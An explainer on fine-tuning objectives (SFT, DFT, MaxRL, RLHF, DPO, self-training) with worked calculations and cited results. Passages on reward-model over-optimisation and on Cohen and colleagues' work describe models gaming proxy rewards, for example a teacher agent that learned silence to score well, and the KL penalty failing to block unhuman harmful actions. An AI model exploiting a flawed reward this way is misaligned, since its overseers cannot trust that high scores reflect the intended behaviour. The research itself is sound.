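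This shift helped a great deal on mathematics. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five small models on 100,000 problems with worked solutions and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks, averaging over 16 attempts. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
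| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

SFT sometimes made models worse. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it lowered the larger Qwen model's accuracy from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%. On the HumanEval coding benchmark, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 62.2% to 54.9%, while DFT raised it to 67.7%.

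Factual questions gave the opposite result. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. A model assigns low probability to the tokens of a fact it hasn't learned, and DFT gives little weight to low-probability tokens. Reverse KL did worst on unfamiliar news, probably for the same reason.

The success in mathematics is weaker support for the reinforcement learning account than it may seem. The derivation concerns whole answers, but the large gain came only from weighting single tokens by their probability. Weighting whole answers left the smaller Qwen model at 15.8%, slightly below where it started, because an answer of several hundred tokens has a probability so close to zero that the loss almost vanishes. Wu and colleagues offer another explanation, which fits the evidence at least as well.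 DFT resembles older methods for learning from noisy demonstrations, which give less weight to actions that are hard to predict. After DFT, the training tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", so the model had apparently stopped learning to copy incidental wording.

Later work suggests that the benefit depends on the data. In a controlled synthetic test, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that DFT can beat SFT when there are too few examples for their difficulty, but that its ability to fit very complex data is limited. *GFT* (2026) applies the correction only to tokens whose probability is below a threshold and trains on the rest at full strength.

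### Next-token prediction as one-token reinforcement learning

Patel's claim that next-token prediction is reinforcement learning with episodes one token long can be put to a numerical test. Take again the prompt that the corpus continues with A 70% of the time and with B 30%, and let the model give A the probability a. In each episode the model guesses a token, and it earns a reward of 1 if its guess matches the token that comes next in the corpus. Its expected reward is

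0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a

The average reward rises steadily with a, the probability that the model outputs A. It is 0.58 for a model that copies the corpus proportions (a = 0.7) and 0.70 for one that always outputs A (a = 1). But the log-loss is lowest at a = 0.7.

In the gradient for a model that has already reached 70/30, sampling A pushes A's logit up by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and sampling B pushes it down by 0.7. In the table, each case contributes its frequency times this push times the reward.

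| Corpus token | Model's guess | Frequency | Push on A's logit | Contribution, reward 1 | Contribution, reward 1/π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 49% | +0.3 | +0.147 | +0.210 |
| A | B | 21% | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 21% | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | B | 9% | −0.7 | −0.063 | −0.210 |
| Total | | | | +0.084 | 0 |

With a reward of 1 for a match, the gradient on A's logit is 0.084, so training moves the model away from the corpus proportions and towards always answering A. The SFT reward is 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 for a correct guess of A and 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33 for a correct guess of B. The larger reward for the rarer answer makes the updates towards A and B cancel exactly, and the model stays at 70/30. Dividing by the model's own probability therefore makes the imitative objective preserve the variety of the data.

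DFT removes the division, so it has the same gradient of 0.084 here and the same end point. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove the general form of this result in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*. Suppose each round of DFT holds the loss weights fixed and trains until the loss is as low as it can go. Each round then multiplies the model's odds between two tokens by their odds in the data. From a start at 50/50, the probability of A in this example would go to 70%, 84%, 93%, 97% and 99% in five rounds. If one token is more common in the data than any other and the model gives it any probability at the start, its probability approaches 100%. Real training stops well before this limit, but Hu and colleagues found that DFT made a model's predictions much more concentrated than SFT did and moved the model further from its starting point.

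Whether this concentration is a fault depends on the task. If a problem has only one correct answer, there is no harm in a model always giving it. But when many answers are valid, as *InfoSFT* (2026) points out, a correct answer may be rare even among experts, and training a model towards certainty on every answer in the data can make it fit individual samples but represent the full range of answers less well. *PriFT* (2026) avoids the feedback by taking the weights from a frozen copy of the pretrained model. According to Hu and colleagues, training then aims at a fixed mixture proportional to the data's probabilities times those of the frozen model. If the frozen model gives A and B 50% each, the target remains 70/30, and if it gives A 30% and B 70%, the target becomes 50/50. Hu and colleagues also show the frozen model the correct final answer, which increases the weight of tokens that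 lead towards it.

Patel's wording could also mean that the reward depends on how much probability the model gave to the true token. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability, the expected reward is exactly minus the log-loss, and the claim is true. But then the model doesn't have to guess, because the score applies to its whole distribution. There is no exploration, and developers can compute the gradient by ordinary calculus, without the policy gradient.

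The claim is also nearly right where the corpus allows only one continuation. Both objectives then favour giving that token a probability of 1, but they approach it at different speeds. If the model starts at 1%, the log-loss gradient on the token's logit is 0.99, while the expected-reward gradient is 0.0099, a hundred times smaller. The reward gradient is smaller because a model that has to guess rarely picks the right token, while a model trained on log loss is shown it every time. Jiang and colleagues have tried one-token episodes in practice with One-Token Rollout, a variant of SFT that treats each prediction as a one-step trajectory and uses the true token as the reward.

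### Reward optimisation as maximum likelihood

The hundredfold difference in speed also appears when a model learns to solve problems whose answers a program can mark right or wrong. Let p be the model's pass rate on a problem, the probability that a sampled answer is correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is the average of p over all problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2026) considers treating correctness as the thing to predict and applying maximum likelihood to it, which would make the objective the average of log p.

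The same gain in pass rate can count differently in the two averages. Raising the pass rate p on a hard problem from 1% to 2% adds 0.01 to the expected reward for that problem, as does raising it on an easier problem from 50% to 51%. But the first improvement adds 0.69 to log p, and the second adds only 0.02. Because ∇log p = (1/p) · ∇p, the likelihood gradient gives a problem a weight of 100 when p is 1% and a weight of 2 when p is 50%, while the expected-reward gradient gives both a weight of 1.

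Developers can't compute log p directly, because a correct answer may come at the end of any of an astronomical number of chains of reasoning, and p is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. Tajwar and colleagues get round this with a standard series for the logarithm:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. It equals 1 − pass@k, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Taking gradients gives

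∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, so Tajwar and colleagues call it a first-order approximation of maximum likelihood. The approximation is close for easy problems but gets worse as problems get harder. At p = 50%, log p is −0.69 and the first term is −0.50. At p = 1%, log p is −4.61, but the first term is only −0.99 and the first 16 terms add up to about −3.2.

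### Dividing by the number of successes

MaxRL, the method that follows from the series, makes one small change to REINFORCE. Suppose the model samples N answers to a problem and K of them are correct. REINFORCE adds up ∇log π for the correct answers and divides by N. MaxRL divides the same sum by K, and makes no update if K is zero. With 16 samples, a problem solved once gets a total weight of 1/16 under REINFORCE, and a problem solved eight times gets 1/2. Under MaxRL both get a weight of 1.

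Tajwar and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average for the first N terms of the series. Drawing more samples therefore moves MaxRL closer to maximum likelihood, while in REINFORCE it reduces the noise in the estimate of an unchanged objective. With a single sample, the two methods are the same.

In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe each MaxRL update as equivalent to a step of maximum-likelihood training on the model's own correct answers, where SFT would use an expert's. REINFORCE trains on the same answers but weights each problem by how often the model solves it. Song and colleagues use the equivalence between MaxRL and maximum-likelihood training to train every stage with one loss.

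Many developers use neither weighting. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO in effect weights each problem by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The table compares the weights.

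| Pass rate | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 samples | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives hard problems more weight than expected reward does and less than maximum likelihood does, but it also gives a high weight to problems that the model almost always solves. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that, when the training set contains many easy problems, this contributes to the known loss of variety in the answers of models trained with GRPO, but they leave that question to future work. The version of MaxRL they run also subtracts a baseline and skips problems without a success, which lowers the weight at a 1% success rate from 14.9 to about 14.0.

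Wu and colleagues improved training by removing a division by a probability, while Tajwar and colleagues improved it by adding one. These results are compatible because the two probabilities measure different things. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time but gives the exact wording of the reference solution a probability of one in a billion. SFT, written as a policy gradient, divides by one billionth and pushes the model towards that wording. MaxRL divides by one half because it counts every correct solution as a success, whatever its wording. A low π(y* | x) may only mean that the answer can be written in many ways, while a low p means that the model usually fails.

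### Tests of MaxRL

Tajwar and colleagues first tried a task where exact maximum likelihood is possible, classifying ImageNet photographs with a standard network. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely tracked ordinary cross-entropy training. REINFORCE made almost no progress from its low initial pass rate, even with many samples.

In the next experiment, a small transformer with about 3 million parameters learned to navigate a million different mazes. The experiment compared MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16.

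A third test trained a model with 360 million parameters on a fixed set of school mathematics problems, GSM8K, for up to 50 passes. GRPO and RLOO improved faster at first and reached their best single-answer accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL trailed them until about pass 30 but reached a higher peak. Its pass@k also stayed above the starting model's for much of training, while the other two methods' pass@k fell sharply.

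The largest experiment trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 samples per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO in single-answer accuracy. It also improved pass@k over both the base model and the GRPO-trained model in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations.

Tajwar and colleagues report that MaxRL makes test-time sampling up to 20 times more efficient than GRPO does, with measured gains of 2.3 to 19.2 times. They compare how many answers each model must generate to have the same chance of including a correct one. At the top of the range, a MaxRL model would need about 52 samples where a GRPO model needed 1,000. Needing fewer samples helps only someone who can pick out the correct answer, and the calculation assumes a perfect verifier. Verification is close to perfect for formal proofs and for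 programs with thorough tests. A user who asks for one answer gets only the much smaller gain in single-answer accuracy.

The developers ran these tests themselves, on models far smaller than leading ones. All the training was on-policy, and the method as they present it needs rewards of 0 or 1. The series also does not show that likelihood is the better goal in general. If a developer wants the highest average accuracy, expected reward measures exactly that. The logarithm places most weight on the problems the model nearly always fails, and some of those may have a wrong answer key. If the model could solve every problem, doing so would maximise both objectives, so the choice between them matters when it can't.

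### Examples, checks and first successes

Neither rewriting changes what people have to supply. The reward in the SFT formula depends on whether an output equals y*, so computing it requires having the example. MaxRL needs an answer key, a test suite or some other check that defines success, but no worked solution. The "likelihood" in its full name is the probability of passing that check.

SFT also supplies the answer, so the model doesn't have to find it by sampling. It can learn from a long answer in one step, even if it would produce that exact text less than once in a billion samples. A developer who estimated the same gradient by sampling from the model would almost always see a reward of zero.

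Counting every correct answer as a success makes successes easier to find, but MaxRL, like REINFORCE, still needs the model to succeed sometimes. For a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts, exact maximum likelihood would give a weight of 10,000, while MaxRL with 16 samples gives just under 16. For their maze experiment, Tajwar and colleagues briefly pretrained the model with supervision so that it would solve some mazes before reinforcement learning began.

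## RLHF as reward held close to the pretrained model

RLHF is used for tasks where a program can't check the result, such as writing a helpful summary or a tactful reply. It learns a reward from people's judgements and then optimises it, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With this penalty, the optimum is the starting model's distribution over answers, reweighted towards those with higher reward, rather than a single best answer. Some researchers therefore describe RLHF as statistical inference, or even as imitation.

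### From preference pairs to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual RLHF procedure. After SFT, a model writes two answers to each prompt, and a person marks the better one. These comparisons are often easier to collect than expert answers.

To turn the marks into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

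P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)] = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer the person preferred and y_l is the other one. This loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt does not change it.

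The first half of RLHF is therefore a prediction task. The formula assumes that all raters share one set of scores and differ only by chance, but real raters often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two well-known RLHF projects in which pairs of raters agreed on 68% of comparisons in one and 72% in the other.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

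The second half of RLHF trains the language model to maximise

J(π) = average of r(x, y) over the model's outputs − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model, normally the model after SFT, and β sets the price of moving away from it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In practice, developers subtract β · log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] from the reward of each sampled answer. They then usually apply proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

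The best possible policy has an exact formula. Leaving the prompt aside and writing the objective as a sum over outputs gives

J(π) = Σ π(y) · {r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]} = −β Σ π(y) log{π(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)]}

The products π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to one. Dividing each by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With this definition, the objective becomes

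J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. Maximising reward under the penalty is therefore the same as minimising reverse KL to π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof.

Suppose the starting model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, the third answer's weight is multiplied by e² ≈ 7.39, so the weights become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.739, and their sum Z is 1.639.

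| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

The probabilities of the first two answers stay in a ratio of two to one throughout, because both answers have the same reward. Without the penalty, the optimal probabilities would be 0, 0 and 1 for any starting model.

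### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the likelihood of new evidence and rescales the result. The pretrained model is the prior, and exp(r/β) is the likelihood. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the distribution of the pretrained model's texts given that they are inoffensive. If each text is either allowed or banned outright, π* gives banned texts a probability of zero and keeps the proportions among the others unchanged. Training then approximates π* with a network, which statisticians call variational inference.

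On this account, RLHF can fail because the reward describes the wrong target or because training does not reach the right one. It also shows that RLHF and SFT both minimise a divergence from a target distribution. SFT has samples from its target, whereas RLHF has no existing samples from its target, π*. Developers can only compute how much more weight π* gives to a text than the starting model does.

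Korbak and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without the KL penalty makes models degenerate. Generative distributional control, which isn't reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to RLHF's by minimising the forward KL divergence to a target distribution. They conclude that the divergence accounts for RLHF's success. But every improvement also depends on the reward, because if the reward were the same for every answer, the penalised optimum would be the starting model.

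The parameter β also fits the Bayesian reading awkwardly. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, choosing β = 0.1 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts this and treats the penalty as setting the strength of the update. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the evidence itself determines how much it counts, whereas developers choose β by trying values. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such choices.

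### DPO

The sum Z runs over every possible answer, so developers can't compute π* directly. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid computing it. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels. Putting the trained model π in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

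−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π₀(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π₀(y_l | x)])

This is the loss of a classifier that predicts which answer in a stored pair people preferred. Developers minimise it by ordinary gradient descent. The gradient raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, applying the same weight to both. This weight is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round, and without it the model could degenerate.

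In the example at β = 0.5, the third answer's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.45 and the first answer's falls from 0.6 to 0.37. The difference between the two log-ratios is 2, and multiplying it by β gives the reward gap of 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap means the third answer is preferred to the first 73% of the time.

A single pair doesn't determine the whole distribution, though. Suppose the data compare only the third answer with the first. A model with probabilities of 0.04, 0.91 and 0.05 has the same loss on that pair, even though the preferred answer is now half as likely as it was at the start and an answer that nobody rated has most of the probability. Enough comparisons involving the second answer would rule this out. RLHF with a separate reward model differs because the reward model scores whatever the language model writes during training, including answers that nobody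 compared.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On film reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones in about 61% of cases, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. People who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's chose DPO's 58% of the time.

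### Imitation of which distribution?

Xiao and colleagues reach their conclusion that RLHF imitates the preference data in two steps. They first let a reward define a policy proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)), and choose the reward so that this policy fits the answers people preferred, by maximum likelihood. For each pair, the loss is

−r(y_w) + log Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y))

The sum again covers all possible answers. Xiao and colleagues replace π₀ in the sum with a distribution that gives each answer in the pair a probability of 50%, which turns the loss into the Bradley–Terry loss plus a constant. In the second step, the language model learns to match the resulting policy by minimising the reverse KL divergence, which is equivalent to the RLHF objective with β = 1.

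The 50/50 substitution changes what the model imitates. If the starting model in the example writes both answers in every pair, and people choose as Bradley–Terry predicts, the third answer makes up 14% of the preferred answers, so a perfect imitator of those answers would give it 14%. RLHF gives it 23% at β = 1 and 45% at β = 0.5. Even if the third answer won every comparison, it would make up at most 19% of the preferred answers, because it appears in only 19% of the pairs, whereas the exponential in π* imposes no such limit.

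RLHF therefore doesn't in general reproduce the distribution of preferred answers. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss fits how often people choose one answer over another, so this step imitates people as judges. The second step extrapolates from those judgements, and does so further when β is small. Xiao and colleagues state their equivalence for β = 1, while the DPO experiments also tried values as low as 0.05.

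Their own results also suggest that trained models do more than copy. A perfect imitator of the preferred answers should win half its comparisons with them. With GPT-4 as the judge, a DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters won 58% on summaries and 59% on dialogue. However, a model that imitated only the better part of the preferred answers could also win more than half, and Xiao and colleagues explain RLHF's advantage over SFT by the mode-seeking character of reverse KL. The win rates are also uncertain because Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, given a simple prompt, likes longer and more repetitive summaries than people do.

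The imitation view did lead to a useful method, direct imitation learning (DIL), which aims to match the distribution of preferred answers without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, accuracy on GSM8K was 46.3% after SFT, 38.7% after DPO and 49.0% after DIL. As the single-pair example illustrates, DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answers during training. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy after DPO to this effect, which was smaller with DIL.

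### Loss of variety

Korbak and colleagues point out that pure reward maximisation would reduce variety even if the reward were perfect. The penalty counteracts this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives some probability to every output that the starting model can produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But that probability may be very small. In the example at β = 0.1, the first answer's probability falls from 60% to 0.03%.

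Real networks can also miss the optimum and lose variety as a result. Suppose any valid answer earns 1 and any other earns 0, and training can reach only two policies. The varied policy gives many kinds of valid answer but is wrong 5% of the time, and its KL from the starting model is 1. The narrow policy always repeats one valid answer, and its KL is 4. At β = 0.1, the varied policy scores 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 and the narrow one scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. At β = 0.01, the scores are 0.94 and 0.96, so the narrow policy scores higher. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the general result that when the network can't represent the ideal target, a small β makes any advantage in validity outweigh closeness to the starting model.

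A large β doesn't fully solve the problem either. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions of KL during reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Raising β sharply reduced reverse KL, which the penalty measures, but forward KL fell much more slowly. The model kept to text that was likely under the starting model but lost some of the starting model's other ways of reasoning. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that preventing collapse no longer depends on the penalty. A similar division keeps SFT at the proportions in its data.

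### Over-optimising the reward model

The formula for π* gives the best policy for whatever reward developers put into it. If the reward model is wrong about some texts, π* gives more weight to the texts that the reward model overrates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of such errors in an experiment that replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, and then trained a language model against each proxy.

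The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL from the starting model, the gold score followed

R = d · (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each setting. Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed and softened the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. DPO doesn't escape the problem by leaving out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes how often GPT-4 prefers the answers of models trained with DPO and similar methods.

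The KL penalty helped less than the theory might suggest. Gao and colleagues found the same gold score with and without it at a given KL divergence from the starting model, so it acted like stopping training earlier. The penalty allowed a higher proxy score at the same KL, but this only widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that the finding may be sensitive to their settings.

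How far a model can usefully move also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the choice of an answer as a choice among independent draws from a bell curve, guided by M comparisons. If the policy may move at most K from the starting model, they prove that no use of the comparisons can raise the average true reward by more than

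σ_R · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ_R is the spread of the true rewards, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the logarithm is 8.7, so moving beyond a KL of 8.7 can't raise this ceiling. Doubling the data raises this KL limit by only about 0.7. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers, so they don't test the law for a full reinforcement learning run.

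### When the starting model is itself an imitator

Developers may also want the penalty to keep a model from doing things that no person in its training data would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty can't be relied on for this, because the starting model only approximates those people. Imitative training makes KL(people ‖ starting model) small, but safety would require KL(trained model ‖ people) to be small, and a penalty measured from the starting model doesn't ensure that.

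Suppose people never take some harmful action in a certain situation, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is very close to the people, with a forward KL of 0.01. A policy that always takes the action has a KL of log 100 ≈ 4.6 from the imitator and an infinite KL from the people. A reward optimiser with a KL budget of 5 from the imitator can therefore choose the harmful action every time.

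Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives shorter explanations more weight. One explanation is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened before, and then maximise the reward. Past data can't lower its weight relative to normal behaviour, because both have made the same predictions so far. If describing the event and the new behaviour takes 20 extra bits, the explanation has roughly a millionth of the weight of normal behaviour. After the event, a policy can switch to maximising reward at a total KL of about 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

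Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher chatting with a student, played by Mixtral. A sentiment classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the reward. The agent's architecture limited its KL from Mixtral over each 256-token episode. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few turns, because Mixtral was itself likely to continue the silence once it had become a pattern. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, the unmodified Mixtral teacher beat this agent 89% of the time and beat an agent with a limit of 10 in 85% of cases.

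Making an outcome certain when it has probability p under the starting model takes a KL divergence of log(1/p), so a limit of 10 nats lets the tuned model always do something that the starting model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, but they couldn't check this against Mixtral's training data. The silent policy was also simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The experiment therefore supports the claim that imitators give non-negligible probability to simple, unhuman behaviour. It doesn't support the further claim that strategies for near-maximal reward are usually simple, and the theorem itself is about an imitator that nobody can build.

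The argument would hold even if KL were a good measure. If the starting model gave an action a probability of exactly zero, any finite KL budget would exclude that action. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that has no practical version yet. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation assigns to it, and asks a person for help when the explanations disagree.

### RLVR without the penalty

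An automatic check doesn't become less accurate just because a model's answers change, so RLVR needs the penalty less than RLHF does. The penalty can also slow learning. *PrAg-PO* (2026) ran GRPO on mathematics with β = 0.04, the original setting in the TRL training library. Training took longer to collapse, but accuracy stayed well below that of a recipe that used varied prompts instead. According to *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), the penalty preserves useful variety when the base model is already capable but may hold back a weak one. ByteDance's DAPO recipe and Mistral's Magistral models, both from 2025, leave out the penalty.

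Removing the penalty changes the ideal result even if β was already tiny. The model in the earlier example solves a problem by algebra four times as often as by trial and error. With a very small positive β, the best policy keeps that ratio and almost never fails. With β = 0, all ratios are equally good, and the one training reaches depends on the algorithm and on which answers the model happens to sample.

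Other parts of the procedure still slow the model's drift. PPO and GRPO limit how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. Gao and colleagues, who left the penalty out of most of their runs, note that this limit makes KL from the starting model grow much more slowly. It also seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, for reasons they couldn't explain. But the limit isn't tied to the starting model, so many small updates can still move the policy far from it. Stopping early limits how far the model moves overall, and training on the model's own outputs tends to keep it near its starting point even without a penalty.

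## Learning from the model's own outputs

Developers can train a model on its own outputs without a policy gradient by applying the ordinary SFT loss to the answers that pass a check. Such methods lie between SFT on other people's answers and full reinforcement learning. Comparing all three helps separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the text's source.

### Sample, check, keep and train

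The model samples several answers to each problem in a set, a program or a reward model marks them, and the model trains on the answers that pass. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning usually means doing this once, while expert iteration repeats the loop with the updated model. The answers that pass are better on average than the model's unfiltered answers, so in each round the model imitates them as it would an expert's. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) applies the loop to written reasoning and keeps a solution if its final answer is correct.

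Developers also have to decide what to carry over from one round to the next. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, pools the successful runs from all rounds so far. Each round restarts from the same base checkpoint, so that drift doesn't build up across rounds. When this loop stops improving the model, training switches to reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically.

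STaR can make a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve without enabling it to solve many more. RRV and colleagues used STaR to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on GSM8K's training questions, then tested it on six harder mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy with one answer per problem rose from 11.08% to 13.02%, but pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, barely changed, from 46.30% to 46.32%. They suspect that the filter mostly kept a few similar patterns of reasoning. When they instead prompted the model to solve each question in two different ways and trained it on both solutions, pass@64 rose to 47.38%, but single-answer accuracy fell to 10.19%.

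According to *Agent Q* (2024), methods in this family tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, especially on reasoning. This is surprising at first, because a training step on filtered answers can be identical to a REINFORCE step.

### When a round equals a REINFORCE step

Suppose a model samples 16 answers to each of two problems and gets eight right on the first problem and one on the second. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, REINFORCE without a baseline adds up ∇log π for the nine correct answers and divides by 32. SFT on those nine answers adds up the same terms and divides by 9. The two updates differ only in size, so adjusting the learning rate makes them identical. If the developers keep only one correct answer per problem, both problems count equally, which on average gives MaxRL's weighting.

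The equality holds only for the first step, because after that the stored answers no longer come from the current model. REINFORCE would sample new answers, while fine-tuning normally continues for many steps on the old ones, which moves the model towards producing answers in the proportions in which they appear in the stored set.

*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows the consequence with a two-armed slot machine. The left arm pays 1 half the time, and the right arm pays 1 every time. A policy that pulls each arm equally often earns 0.75 on average. Among its successes, right pulls outnumber left pulls two to one, so a policy that imitates those successes perfectly pulls the right arm two thirds of the time and earns 0.83 on average. REINFORCE would keep improving the policy until it always pulled the right arm and earned 1.

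The developers can close the gap by repeatedly sampling from the updated policy and filtering the results, which doubles the odds in favour of the right arm each time. Its probability rises to 67% after the first round, then to 80%, 89%, 94% and 97% over the next four.

Success in this example depends partly on luck. But when a language model solves a mathematics problem, whether the answer is right depends only on the text it writes, so a perfect imitator of its correct answers would never fail on that problem. The two-arm result applies more directly to agents, whose runs may succeed or fail for reasons outside their control, such as a website that doesn't load. For single-turn problems, a larger obstacle is that real networks imitate imperfectly and have to generalise to new problems.

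At the first step, discarding the failures gives the same expected update direction as keeping them with negative weights. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, for example, subtracting the average reward gives each correct answer a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. This doesn't change the expected direction, because the average of ∇log π over a model's own outputs is zero. For the same reason, a model that imitates its own unfiltered outputs doesn't change on average, so all the learning in the loop comes from the selection.

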